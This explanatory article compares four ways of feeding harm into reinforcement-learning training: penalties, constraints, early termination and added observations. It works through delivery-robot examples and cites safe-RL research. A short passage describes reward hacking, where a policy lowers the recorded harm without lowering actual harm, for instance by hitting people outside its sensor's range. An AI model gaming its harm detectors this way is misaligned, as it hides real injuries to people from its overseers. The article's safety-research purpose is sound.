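# Whether Harm Should Enter an Agent's Training as Penalty, Constraint, Observation or Episode Termination

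## What are the four ways to tell a learning agent about harm?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour so that high scores become more frequent. Engineers use the method to control robots, play games and train language models. Some errors made during learning hurt people or break things. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated training tasks, gives the example of a factory robot arm. Early in training, the arm may flail at random because it has not yet learned what to do, and it can hit someone nearby.

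A designer who wants the arm to learn better has to get information about the harm into its training. Four common ways to do this are to subtract points when harm occurs, set a limit on total harm, end the attempt at the moment of harm, or add the harm to the inputs to the arm's controller.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, a complete description of the environment at that moment. The agent receives an *observation*, which may omit parts of the state, and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a *reward*, a single number r, and moves to its next state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching page, distinguishes state from observation but warns that the literature often uses "state" for both. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions.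 In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters.

An *episode* is one complete attempt, such as one game or one delivery. It finishes in a terminal state, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as a state that leads only to itself and pays zero reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and it is the quantity the agent learns to make as large as possible. Often the sum uses *discounting*, which shrinks later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

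G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at 15 steps away and 0.84 at 17, and the agent does slightly better by hurrying. One can also read γ as a survival probability, as if the interaction had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

The *value function* gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from there. Because value includes later rewards, an empty corridor that gives no reward itself still has a high value if it leads to the customer's door. *Exploration* means trying actions whose results are still uncertain, even when a familiar action looks better. Without it, an agent can settle on the first tolerable behaviour it finds and never discover a better one.

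A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so if a rule depends on how much harm the agent has already done in the episode, the state has to include that running total.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes, and each delivery is one episode. The short route gives a reward of 10 but has a 0.2 probability of causing harm, such as bumping into someone in a narrow passage. The long route gives a reward of 6 and causes no harm. The robot keeps its reward even when it causes harm, unless a variant of the example changes that rule.

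The *harm signal*, c, is a separate number that records how much harm occurred at a step, here 1 for a bump and 0 otherwise. The technical literature calls this number the cost. So far, c has no effect on the robot's learning, because the robot's reward consists only of its pay, which a bump doesn't change.

### The four encodings

The four methods differ mainly in where they send the harm signal, as the code of Safety Gym shows. After every action, a Safety Gym environment returns the next observation, the reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and a bundle of side information. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper that introduced Safety Gym, puts the harm signal in the side information, which an ordinary learning algorithm ignores. To make that number affect learning, a designer can subtract it from the reward as a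 penalty, limit it with a constraint, add it to the observation, or use it to end the episode.

| Encoding | Rule | Where the harm signal goes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | the reward becomes r − wc | into the reward |
| Harm limit | maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d | to the learning algorithm, which compares total harm with d |
| Early termination | the episode ends at the first step where c > 0 | into the end-of-episode flag |
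| Observation | the observation o becomes (o, c), or o with the running total of c | into the observation |

With a *penalty*, the designer picks a number w, the *penalty weight*, and the agent loses w units of reward for each unit of harm. With w = 5, a delivery on which the robot bumps into someone scores 5 instead of 10. The learning algorithm needs no change, since it still receives one number per step. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, with the fine fixed before training starts. Some papers classify this as "reward shaping", including *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models that take in images and language.

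The *harm limit*, formally called a *constrained MDP*, measures reward and harm separately. The agent maximizes E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d, where R is the total reward in an episode, C is the total harm, E is the average over many episodes, and d is the ceiling on average harm. The problem statement doesn't convert harm into points. It rules out every policy whose average harm exceeds d, however much reward the policy earns, and selects the one with the highest average reward from the rest. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to a 1999 work by Eitan Altman. In the car example, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. This adjustable fine is called a *Lagrange multiplier*.

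A policy that does no harm in nine episodes and 10 units of harm in the tenth satisfies an average limit of 1 unit per episode. A designer who cannot accept the tenth episode needs a *hard constraint*, one that must hold in every episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common formulations. These range in strictness from a limit on the average total, as in the table above, to a requirement that harm stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1. For tasks without episodes, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, point out that a limit on discounted harm does not necessarily keep the long-run average under the corresponding limit.

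*Early termination* ends the episode at the harmful step without subtracting any reward. The agent keeps what it has already earned but loses whatever it would have earned afterwards, so the loss depends on how much reward still lay ahead. Simulated walking tasks have long ended the episode when the walker's centre of mass drops too low. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the practice and includes a version that ends the episode only once the running total of harm passes a set allowance. The learning calculation must count no reward after the episode ends. Stopping an episode while still counting the reward that could have followed is *truncation*, which has a different effect.

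Adding a measure of harm to the agent's *observation* does not change the reward or the length of the episode. Researchers call the general technique *state augmentation*. The added number may be the harm from the latest step, the total so far, or, as is often the case, the *harm budget*, which is the amount still allowed in the current episode. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), this number starts at the full budget and indicates how far the agent is from the unsafe region. The added input can also be a forecast. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a model on experience from the many policies the agent has had during training, and gives the agent the model's estimate of how close it is to an unsafe state.

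### Incentives and information

Penalties, limits and early termination all change the agent's incentives. A penalty changes the reward, a limit changes which policies are acceptable, and early termination changes how much reward the agent can collect. An added observation changes only the information available to the agent. If the reward takes no account of harm, the agent has no incentive to use that information to avoid harm. For example, a robot that can see how many times it has bumped into things, but gets the same reward regardless, has no incentive to be more careful. The agent may still use the information for something else, since a policy will exploit any input that helps predict reward.

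For this reason researchers nearly always pair the observation with one of the other encodings:

- *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state. As Yu and colleagues write out its objective, the reward also drops to minus infinity once the budget falls below zero.
- *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated harm to the state. It subtracts nothing while the total stays within the limit, charges for the whole accumulated amount at the crossing, and penalises each further unit after that.
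- Yu and colleagues add the running excess of harm over what the constraint permits. Their penalty for a further violation is zero while the agent is comfortably within the limit, grows as the excess builds up, and then levels off at a fixed maximum.

Early termination also tends to be combined with other encodings. Sun and colleagues' formal definition includes a special reward for the terminating event, which they set low enough to act as a penalty, and a running total of harm in the state. The total keeps the process Markov, and their theory considers only policies that ignore it. Kushwaha and colleagues likewise describe encoding a rule that allows no violations as a move to a permanent failure state "with heavy penalty". An experiment named for one encoding may therefore be testing two or three, and its result applies to the combination.

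### Four outcomes, and two times at which harm occurs

A comparison of encodings has to say what counts as a good result. Four outcomes matter here.

*Learned caution* is the degree to which the finished policy avoids harm when doing so reduces reward. More caution is not always better, since a delivery robot that never leaves the depot hits nobody but also delivers nothing.

*Exploration*, as an outcome, is how much of the environment the agent tries during training, and in particular whether it finds the behaviour that is both safe and earns high reward. An encoding can interfere with this by penalising early mistakes heavily or by cutting episodes short.

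*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training signal in a way its designer did not intend. With harm, the typical worry is a policy that lowers the recorded harm without reducing the actual harm, for instance by bumping into people only when they are out of the sensor's range.

*Final performance* is how well the finished policy does the task. The fair measure is the task reward r alone, because scores in r − wc are not comparable between agents with different penalty weights and mean nothing for an agent trained under a limit.

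An agent can do harm while it is still learning, as well as after training. Two robots may end up with identical policies after one has bumped into forty people and the other into four thousand. The difference doesn't matter in a simulator, but it may be the most important fact about the two training runs if they took place on a real pavement. Ray and colleagues expected that tasks involving people would be hard to simulate and would push training into the real world, so they recommended three measurements: the finished policy's return, the finished policy's harm, and the harm rate over the whole of training, which is all the harm done divided by all the steps taken. Multiplying the rate by the average episode length gives the average harm per training episode, which can be compared with the limit d. For example, a rate of 0.02 with episodes of 1,000 steps gives 20 units of harm per episode.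 They admit that a run with violent swings in harm can have the same rate as a steady one. In a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bista repeats the three measures and advises readers never to judge safe reinforcement learning by final reward alone.

Ray and colleagues also proposed ranking every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that stays within it, regardless of reward. This makes sense if the limit is a real requirement, but it puts agents trained with a fixed penalty at a disadvantage, because their training did not use the limit.

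### Something has to detect the harm

All four rules use the signal c, so they all depend on a detector. In a simulator, the detector is a few lines of code. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses detectors for running into obstacles or hazardous areas, exceeding a speed limit, rising too high, touching the ground with a forbidden limb and leaving the permitted region. Some return only yes or no, while others return a value that grows with the size of the violation. Which kind is used affects what an agent can learn. Safety Gym's default signal is 1 for any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, so brushing against an object for one step counts the same as ramming it.

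All four encodings miss any harm outside the detector's definition. For example, Safety Gym's easier navigation tasks contain a vase that represents fragile objects, but hitting it does not count as a safety violation. An agent could hit the vase in every episode and still have a perfect safety record.

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that a designer who can write a faulty reward can also write a faulty harm signal, so a separate signal only moves the problem. Ray and colleagues answer that a harm signal can be learned from human judgements, just as a reward can. They also conjecture that it should carry over between tasks better than a reward does, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Even if they are right, a learned detector can have gaps like any other. If the delivery robot's only bump sensor is on its front, hitting a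 pedestrian with its side produces c = 0. The robot then loses no points, uses up none of its limit, carries on with the episode and observes nothing unusual.

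## How large must a penalty be, and what goes wrong when it is too small or too large?

A penalty weight sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of harm. In the delivery example, the short route earns a reward of 10 and causes one unit of harm with probability 0.2, so its expected score under a weight w is 10 − 0.2w. The long route scores 6 whatever the weight. The two scores are equal when w = 20.

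If the penalty weight is below 20, a robot that maximises its score takes the short route on every delivery and bumps into someone on one delivery in five. If the weight is above 20, it never takes the short route. Raising the weight from 5 to 19, or from 21 to 1,000, does not change its behaviour. No weight makes the robot use the short route for a tenth of its deliveries, for example, which is a problem if the designer wants to use the penalty to keep harm within a set limit.

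The robot switches routes when the weight reaches the extra reward divided by the extra harm, here (10 − 6)/0.2 = 20. If the customer doubles both payments, the switching point doubles to 40. With the original payments but a quieter passage, where a bump has a probability of only 0.02, it is 200. Adding routes can add switching points. With a third route that pays 9 and has a 0.1 chance of harm, the robot would change routes at a weight of 10 and again at 30. In a task with thousands of possible paths, behavior can change fairly smoothly as the weight rises.

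None of this is a problem for a designer who can put a number on how bad a bump is, set the weight to match, and accept whatever the robot then does. But many designers have no such number in mind and want the robot to avoid all the harm it can. They need a weight that exceeds the switching point everywhere in the environment, including in places they haven't thought about.

### When harm comes some time after the mistake

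A robot that enters a corridor too fast to stop has made its mistake before it hits anyone. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, work out how large a penalty has to be in such cases. They divide the states of a system into those from which the agent can still avoid failure forever, a set known as the *viability kernel*, and those from which failure is certain whatever the agent does. They assume that the system is deterministic, that the agent starts inside the kernel, and that failure follows within T steps once the agent leaves it. They then prove that any penalty above the following finite value makes every optimal policy avoid failure:

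p* = [ R_U (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T

The bracket is an upper estimate of what the agent could gain by failing. Its first term is the most reward the agent could collect on the way to failure, if every step there gave the maximum reward, R_U. The second compares the best immediate reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, r_out, with the worst for an action that does, r_in. V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel. A penalty that arrives T steps after the mistake is discounted to γ^T of its size, so dividing by γ^T undoes the discounting.

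This last factor can dominate the rest. With T = 50, it multiplies the bracket by about 1.7 when γ = 0.99 and by about 194 when γ = 0.9. A short-sighted agent may therefore need a far larger penalty than a more patient one to avoid the same crash.

In this theory a penalty can be too small but never too large. When the penalty is above the threshold, an optimal policy never fails, so it never incurs the penalty, and it earns the highest reward available to any safe policy. The delivery robot on the long route scores 6 whether the weight is 21 or 21,000. But the proof concerns policies that are already optimal, and an agent in training learns by trial and error with an approximate value function. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may cause poor exploration or numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

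### The Minmax penalty

Even a careful robot sometimes falls by chance on a slippery floor, so no penalty can bring the harm to zero. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) therefore call a policy safe if, from every starting state, it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible. They look for the smallest penalty that guarantees such a policy whatever the other rewards are.

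Their setting is narrower than the penalties described so far. Every unsafe state ends the episode, so the method combines a penalty with early termination. The penalty replaces the reward at the final step instead of adding to it. Rewards are not discounted, and the analysis covers only deterministic policies that are certain to finish the episode eventually.

Two properties of the environment determine the penalty. *Controllability*, C, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety:

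C = min over pairs of different policies π₁, π₂ of [ max over states s of |P_s(safe ending under π₁) − P_s(safe ending under π₂)| ]

The *diameter*, D, measures how long an episode can last:

D = max over states and policies of the expected number of steps until the episode ends

If R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step, the Minmax penalty is

R̄_MIN = min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) D/C }

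The second expression repeats the exchange-rate calculation with worst cases in place of known numbers. An unsafe policy can gain at most about (R_MAX − R_MIN) per step for D steps, and switching to a safer policy lowers the probability of harm by at least C. Dividing the maximum total gain by C therefore gives a penalty that outweighs any possible gain. Taken literally, the definition of C makes it zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, as in any building with two safe corridors. But Nangue Tasse and colleagues give deterministic tasks a controllability C of 1, so they evidently mean to compare only policies that differ in safety.

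Their worked example, the *chain-walk*, has four states. The agent starts in s₀ and should reach the goal s₃ without entering the unsafe state s₁. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the episode ends. From s₀, one action leads to s₁ and the other leads through s₂ to the goal. With no randomness, the unsafe ending takes one step and scores −1, and the goal takes two steps and scores −2, so the best policy is to enter the unsafe state. This policy stops being the best once the reward for entering s₁ is less than −2. With R_MIN = −1, R_MAX = 0, D = 2 and C = 1, the formula also gives −2.

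A parameter p adds randomness. As p rises, the agent is more likely to get stuck in s₂, losing a point at every step, and the quick unsafe exit becomes more attractive. Controllability falls to zero at p = 0.5, where the outcome no longer depends on the agent's actions, and is also zero at p = 1, where the agent can never get from s₂ to the goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties based on only one of the two properties. The penalty based on diameter alone did worst and produced unsafe policies when p was close to 1. Controllability alone was enough near p = 0.5, although its penalty was somewhat milder than the full formula's.

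According to the 2023 theorem, every optimal policy is safe if the reward in every unsafe state is below R̄_MIN, and the optimal policy is unsafe if the reward in every unsafe state is above it. The second claim is too strong, as the two routes show. Suppose a bump now ends the delivery and the robot receives the penalty instead of its usual reward. Rewards run from 6 to 10, each route counts as one step, and the routes differ in safety by 0.2, so the formula gives (6 − 10)/0.2 = −20. But the short route's expected score is 0.8 × 10 plus 0.2 times the penalty, which drops below 6 as soon as the penalty is harsher than −10. A penalty of −15 therefore keeps the robot on the long route, even though it is milder than −20.

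*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a revised workshop version with the same title, no longer claims to give the Minmax penalty exactly. It defines the penalty as the smallest one that works and uses D and C only to bound it from above and below. It also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

The practical algorithm does not estimate C or D. It tracks the lowest and highest rewards the agent has received and the lowest and highest values its value function has assigned to any state, all starting from zero. The penalty is the lowest value minus the highest, or the lowest reward if that is lower. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with this penalty. The calculation treats C as 1, which suits a deterministic environment. In a noisy one, each accident reduces the lowest value and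 makes the next penalty harsher. Because the algorithm keeps only extremes, the penalty can grow but never shrink, and one very inaccurate value estimate early in training can permanently inflate it.

This simple rule has stayed in use longer than the original theorem. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) present the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values as the whole method, and stress that the designer has no setting to tune.

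### How the learned penalty performed

In their 2023 paper, Nangue Tasse and colleagues first test the rule on a small grid with a patch of lava next to the agent's starting square. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 per step, and with probability 0.25 a random action replaces the one it chose. They ran a basic learning algorithm for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. Among fixed lava penalties between 0 and −5, small ones produced agents that walked into the lava, and large ones lengthened training. The learned penalty fell between these extremes, with few failures and a reasonable training time. When they varied the chance of a random action from 0 to 0.5, the learned penalty grew with the noise and the agent took longer routes around the lava. Failures still became more common, because an agent that starts beside the lava sometimes slips in whatever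 its policy.

The larger test uses a Safety Gym task in which a simple simulated robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the task harder by ending the episode at the first collision and giving a reward of −1. Episodes otherwise last up to 1,000 steps, and each result is an average of 10 runs. The baseline was trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that restricts how far each update can change the policy. They also tested two constrained algorithms, a Lagrangian version of TRPO and constrained policy optimisation, both with a harm limit of zero.

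All three learned to collect reward quickly along risky paths. Their returns were high, but their episodes were short and usually ended in a collision. TRPO with the learned penalty in place of the −1 failed far less often and still reached goals, though its returns were lower, partly because the task rewards all movement towards the goal and detours forgo some of that reward. Plain TRPO faced the same termination rule, so the difference between those two agents comes from the size of the penalty, and −1 was too small. In another task, which had a single large hazard, adding random actions made little difference to failures or returns over 5 runs.

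The method treats all harm as equally bad, and its agents keep well away from everything. Nangue Tasse and colleagues concede that breaking a vase should count for less than hitting a baby. They suggest scaling the penalty down for lesser harms, but someone would again have to choose how much each harm counts.

### What happens when researchers vary the penalty

In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained the same agent repeatedly under different fixed penalties, to motivate a method that corrects a robot's unsafe actions before it carries them out. The agent is a simulated arm with two joints that moves in a plane and must bring its tip to a target while avoiding an obstacle. It earns 2 points for every step it spends within 3 cm of the target, minus its distance from the target. Episodes last at most 200 steps. A collision incurs the penalty and also ends the episode,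 so early termination applies at every penalty size. Each setting ran for 15,000 episodes with three random seeds.

With a collision penalty of 20, equal to the bonus for ten steps near the target, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. It rushed to the target for the bonus and sometimes hit the obstacle on the way, which merely started a new episode. With a penalty of 1,000, two and a half times the most an episode can earn in bonuses (400 points), collisions became rarer, but the arm stayed close to its starting position and ignored targets farther away. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar rewards, but the arm trained with 200 had half as many collisions.

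The result at 1,000 is consistent with the theory, though it appears to conflict with it. A policy that reaches the far targets without touching anything would incur no penalty and would score higher than staying still. The arm did not find that policy because, early in training, moving toward the targets leads to enough collisions with the obstacle to make moving appear worse than staying still.

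Simulated pedestrians show the same two failures on a very different scale. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) trained groups of virtual people to reach their destinations without bumping into each other. A collision deducts points at every step it lasts, twelve times a second, and does not end the episode. In a scene with 12 people on a circle, the best penalty was about 0.05 per step, and people reached their destinations less reliably when it was much higher or lower. In the study's reward settings, arriving earns 10 points, which equals the total penalty for 200 steps of contact at 0.05 per step.

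Kwiatkowski and colleagues then extended the range of penalties to 20 in a scene where 50 people cross at the intersection of two corridors. Most of them stood still. They rarely collided and used the least energy of any group. The study had adopted energy use as an independent check on the quality of movement, but standing still uses less energy than walking, and the time limit was too short for the energy used while waiting to add up. The failure was visible only in the share of people who arrived.

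The penalties of 0.05, 20 and 200 can't be compared, because one applies per twelfth of a second of contact, the others apply per crash, and they are set against different rewards. A penalty copied from a published study into another task is meaningless without the study's reward scale and its rule for counting harm.

### Penalties that begin before contact

Even a penalty well above the switching point only discourages touching an obstacle. It leaves every path that avoids contact equally good, whether the gap is a millimetre or half a metre. If longer paths take more time, the best policy is to pass as close to the obstacle as possible without touching it. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) tested whether a larger penalty would fix this.

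In Hao's simulation, a robot arm reaches for goals behind two pillars. The pillars stay in roughly the same place, but the arm gets information about them only through its reward. It can pass straight through a pillar without ending the episode, and the basic collision penalty is 0.2 for each step inside. All training used pillars with a radius of 30 mm, and the tests went up to 55 mm, so a policy that only just cleared the training pillars would hit the wider ones. Hao tried penalties 25 and 50 times as large as the basic one. For comparison, Hao also kept the basic penalty and added a graded one, an *artificial potential*, which begins 80 mm from a pillar's surface and rises with the square of how far the arm has entered that zone.

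| Collision penalty | Graded potential | Training runs | Mean clearance at 30 mm | Goals reached without collision, 30 mm | Goals reached without collision, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | no | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | no | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| 0.2 | yes | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The 25-fold increase had no visible effect on clearance. The 50-fold increase cut the collision rate at the training size from 6.5% to 1.0%, but it increased clearance only in some runs. With the widest pillars, only 2 of the 10 arms still succeeded more than half the time, compared with all 30 arms that had the graded potential. The version with the potential also penalized passing over the top of the pillars, but a control run with only that extra term showed no benefit.

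Hao tested only two larger penalties in the full comparison, on one simulated task, and doesn't rule out that a still larger one would work. With the graded penalty, paths were about 19% longer, and in nearly 6% of episodes at the training size the agent neither collided nor reached the goal. Doubling the weight of the potential prevented 3 of 10 arms from learning the task, so a graded penalty can also be too large. It also needs a better detector than an ordinary penalty, for which a contact sensor is enough, because the potential requires the distance to each pillar at every step of training.

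### Catastrophes too rare to learn from

Rare harm raises the switching point and makes the penalty harder to learn from. Suppose the short route causes a serious accident once in 10,000 deliveries. The weight must then exceed 4/0.0001 = 40,000 to keep the robot off that route. But a robot that takes the short route 1,000 times during training has a 90% chance of having no accident, in which case the penalty has no effect on what it learns, however large the weight.

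An agent that has seen accidents can also forget them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how this happens in a deep Q-network, an agent whose neural network estimates the future reward of each possible action. The network trains on samples from a store of past experience, usually the most recent part of it. Once the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, old examples drop out of the store and no new ones replace them. The network keeps changing, but nothing corrects its estimates for the dangerous states, and eventually the agent returns to them and has the accident again. The paper compares this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that it shouldn't. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the experiences that carried it are no longer in the training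 data.

The difficulty persists in newer methods. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, so the agent's estimate of which states are safe gets worse and the agent becomes less safe.

*Intrinsic fear* gives the agent a second network trained to recognise danger. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states before it into a danger store and the episode's earlier states into a safe store, where k is the *fear radius*. The second network trains on equal numbers of states from both stores and outputs F(s), the estimated probability that state s leads to catastrophe within the fear radius. The danger store keeps every state added to it, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

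When the agent updates its estimate for an action, the algorithm subtracts λF(s′), where s′ is the state the action led to and λ is a fixed *fear factor*. If the action ends the episode, the algorithm subtracts the full λ. This penalty is graded like Hao's, but the agent learns from its own accidents where the danger begins. Lipton and colleagues raise λ gradually from zero during early training because they found that this made large values more stable.

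They also bound how much reward the fear penalty can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, a policy trained with a perfectly accurate fear network loses at most λε in average reward. With λ = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.05. The bound is of little use when the best route is always close to danger, as on a narrow mountain road.

In the experiments, ordinary deep Q-networks kept returning to catastrophic states even in toy problems, while agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid them indefinitely. Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on several Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised scores in Seaquest and Asteroids, reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids, and produced the largest improvement in Freeway.

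The fear radius mattered a good deal. When it was too small, the network predicted danger only in states where the catastrophe was already unavoidable, so the penalty came too late to change anything. In the terms of Massiani and colleagues, the penalty has to start inside the viability kernel. The danger store also starts empty, so the agent has to cause some catastrophes before the network can predict any.

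## Is a constraint just a penalty with the right weight?

A designer who will accept an average of 0.1 bumps per delivery can set that as the robot's harm limit. If the robot takes the short route with probability q and the long route otherwise, its expected reward is 6 + 4q and its expected harm is 0.2q. The limit caps q at 0.5, and reward rises with q, so the best policy takes each route half the time and earns 8 on average.

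No fixed penalty weight makes the half-and-half policy the only optimal one. Below the switching point of 20, the penalised robot always takes the short route, and above it, the robot always takes the other. At exactly 20, both routes score 6, and so does every mixture of them. The half-and-half policy is then optimal, but so is always taking the short route, which does twice the permitted harm, and the training signal doesn't favour one over the other.

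The number 20 is still meaningful as the problem's Lagrange multiplier, which is the extra reward the robot can earn per additional bump permitted. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.11, for example, would let the robot take the short route on 55% of trips and earn 8.2. But the multiplier is also 20 at a limit of 0.05, where the robot earns 7, and at every other limit between 0 and 0.2. In this example, someone who knew the correct penalty per bump could not work out from it how many bumps the designer had allowed.

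### The Lagrangian and its dual

The general version of this calculation starts from the *Lagrangian*, which combines reward and harm into one score. For a policy π, a harm limit d and a multiplier λ of at least zero, it is

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

With λ fixed, this is a penalty of weight λ plus the constant λd, which has no effect on which policy scores highest. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore maximise it. The maximum over all policies, g(λ), is the *dual function*. It can never be lower than the best reward available within the limit, because a policy that respects the limit has E[C] − d at or below zero, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that brings this upper bound down as far as possible. For the delivery robot,

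g(λ) = 10 − 0.1λ when λ ≤ 20, and 6 + 0.1λ when λ ≥ 20

The lowest point is 8, at λ = 20, and the best constrained policy also earns 8. The difference between these two values is the *duality gap*, which is zero here.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds beyond the example whenever rewards and harm signals are bounded and at least one policy keeps harm strictly below the limit (*Slater's condition*). The result isn't obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of a policy's action probabilities, and non-concave problems often have a duality gap.

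The proof uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. For any two policies, a third has visit frequencies that are a weighted average of theirs, so its reward and harm are the same weighted average. Combining the best policies for a strict and a loose harm limit in this way gives a policy that meets any chosen limit in between, with a reward on the straight line joining theirs. The graph of the best achievable reward against the limit therefore never falls below the line between any two of its points, and standard optimisation theory then gives a zero gap. For the robot, the graph is a straight line from a reward of 6 with no harm to 10 with harm of 0.2.

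A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if it can match any policy to within ε in every state, the visit frequencies differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the loss from using the network is proportional to that bound. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 100ε, so their claim that using a network comes at "almost no price" depends on a very good network when the agent looks far ahead.

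The gap can reappear when the problem changes. If the robot may use only deterministic policies, which never randomise, the most it can earn within the limit of 0.1 is 6, while the dual still gives 8. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which the designer knows only a range for a transition probability and wants the limit to hold across that range. The gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) replaces plain averages with measures that give bad outcomes more weight, and it needs an extra assumption to make its Lagrangian exact.

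### Why the best policy may have to be random

A zero gap means that the right multiplier gives the right *value*, but maximising the score at that multiplier may still give the wrong *policy*. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls overlooking this the scalarization fallacy. An ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy whatever the reward, so if maximising the penalised score were enough, some deterministic policy would always solve the constrained problem. But in some constrained problems, such as the two routes, every deterministic policy is either over the limit or worse than a randomised one. The constrained optimum is then one of infinitely many policies that maximise the Lagrangian.

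Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each option a third of the time, all her strategies have the same expected winnings, so she can't work out how to play from Bob's strategy alone. She should still pick each option a third of the time, because anything else would give Bob a reason to change. The solution of a constrained MDP has to be stable in the same way. Once the policy is fixed, changing the multiplier must not improve the objective it is chosen to optimize.

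His own example has two states, left and right. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and score 0, or move right, which gains 1 unit of reward but loses 1 unit on a second score, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the right gains 1 on both. Only the first step counts. If 80% of episodes start on the left, the best policy stays there with probability 0.75 and earns an average reward of 0.4, whereas the best deterministic policy within the limit earns 0.2. The best probability depends on where episodes start. If more of them started on the right, the agent should move more often from the left, because the gains from starting on the right would offset more of the losses. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, one policy is best wherever the agent starts.

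Little randomness is needed. With n limits, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, a result Szepesvári takes from Altman's book. Still, he expects people to be reluctant to accept randomisation in applications such as autonomous driving, because it is difficult to explain and makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable. But without randomisation, even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of limits is NP-hard.

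Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a task unrelated to harm. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as it can in a third region between them. Flipping a coin at every step solves the task. With fixed weights on the two requirements, the agent either spends as little time as it can in both regions or settles permanently in one of them, unless both weights are exactly 1. In that case every policy scores the same, so the score doesn't distinguish the optimal policy from the others.

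They avoid this problem by letting the weights keep changing after training and having the agent observe them. A weight rises while the agent is behind on its requirement for a region and falls once it has caught up. The agent therefore switches between policies that are each wrong on their own but meet the requirements when averaged over time. A delivery robot would alternate between the short route and the long one. The argument above would not apply to it, because its reward would no longer be a fixed function of what it does.

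### Can a single reward express every goal?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If this were always true, a constraint would only be a clumsy way of writing a reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is restrictive for anyone who starts with limits on expected totals. He still recommends that researchers concentrate on single-reward problems, because algorithms for those can be used as parts of algorithms for constrained problems.

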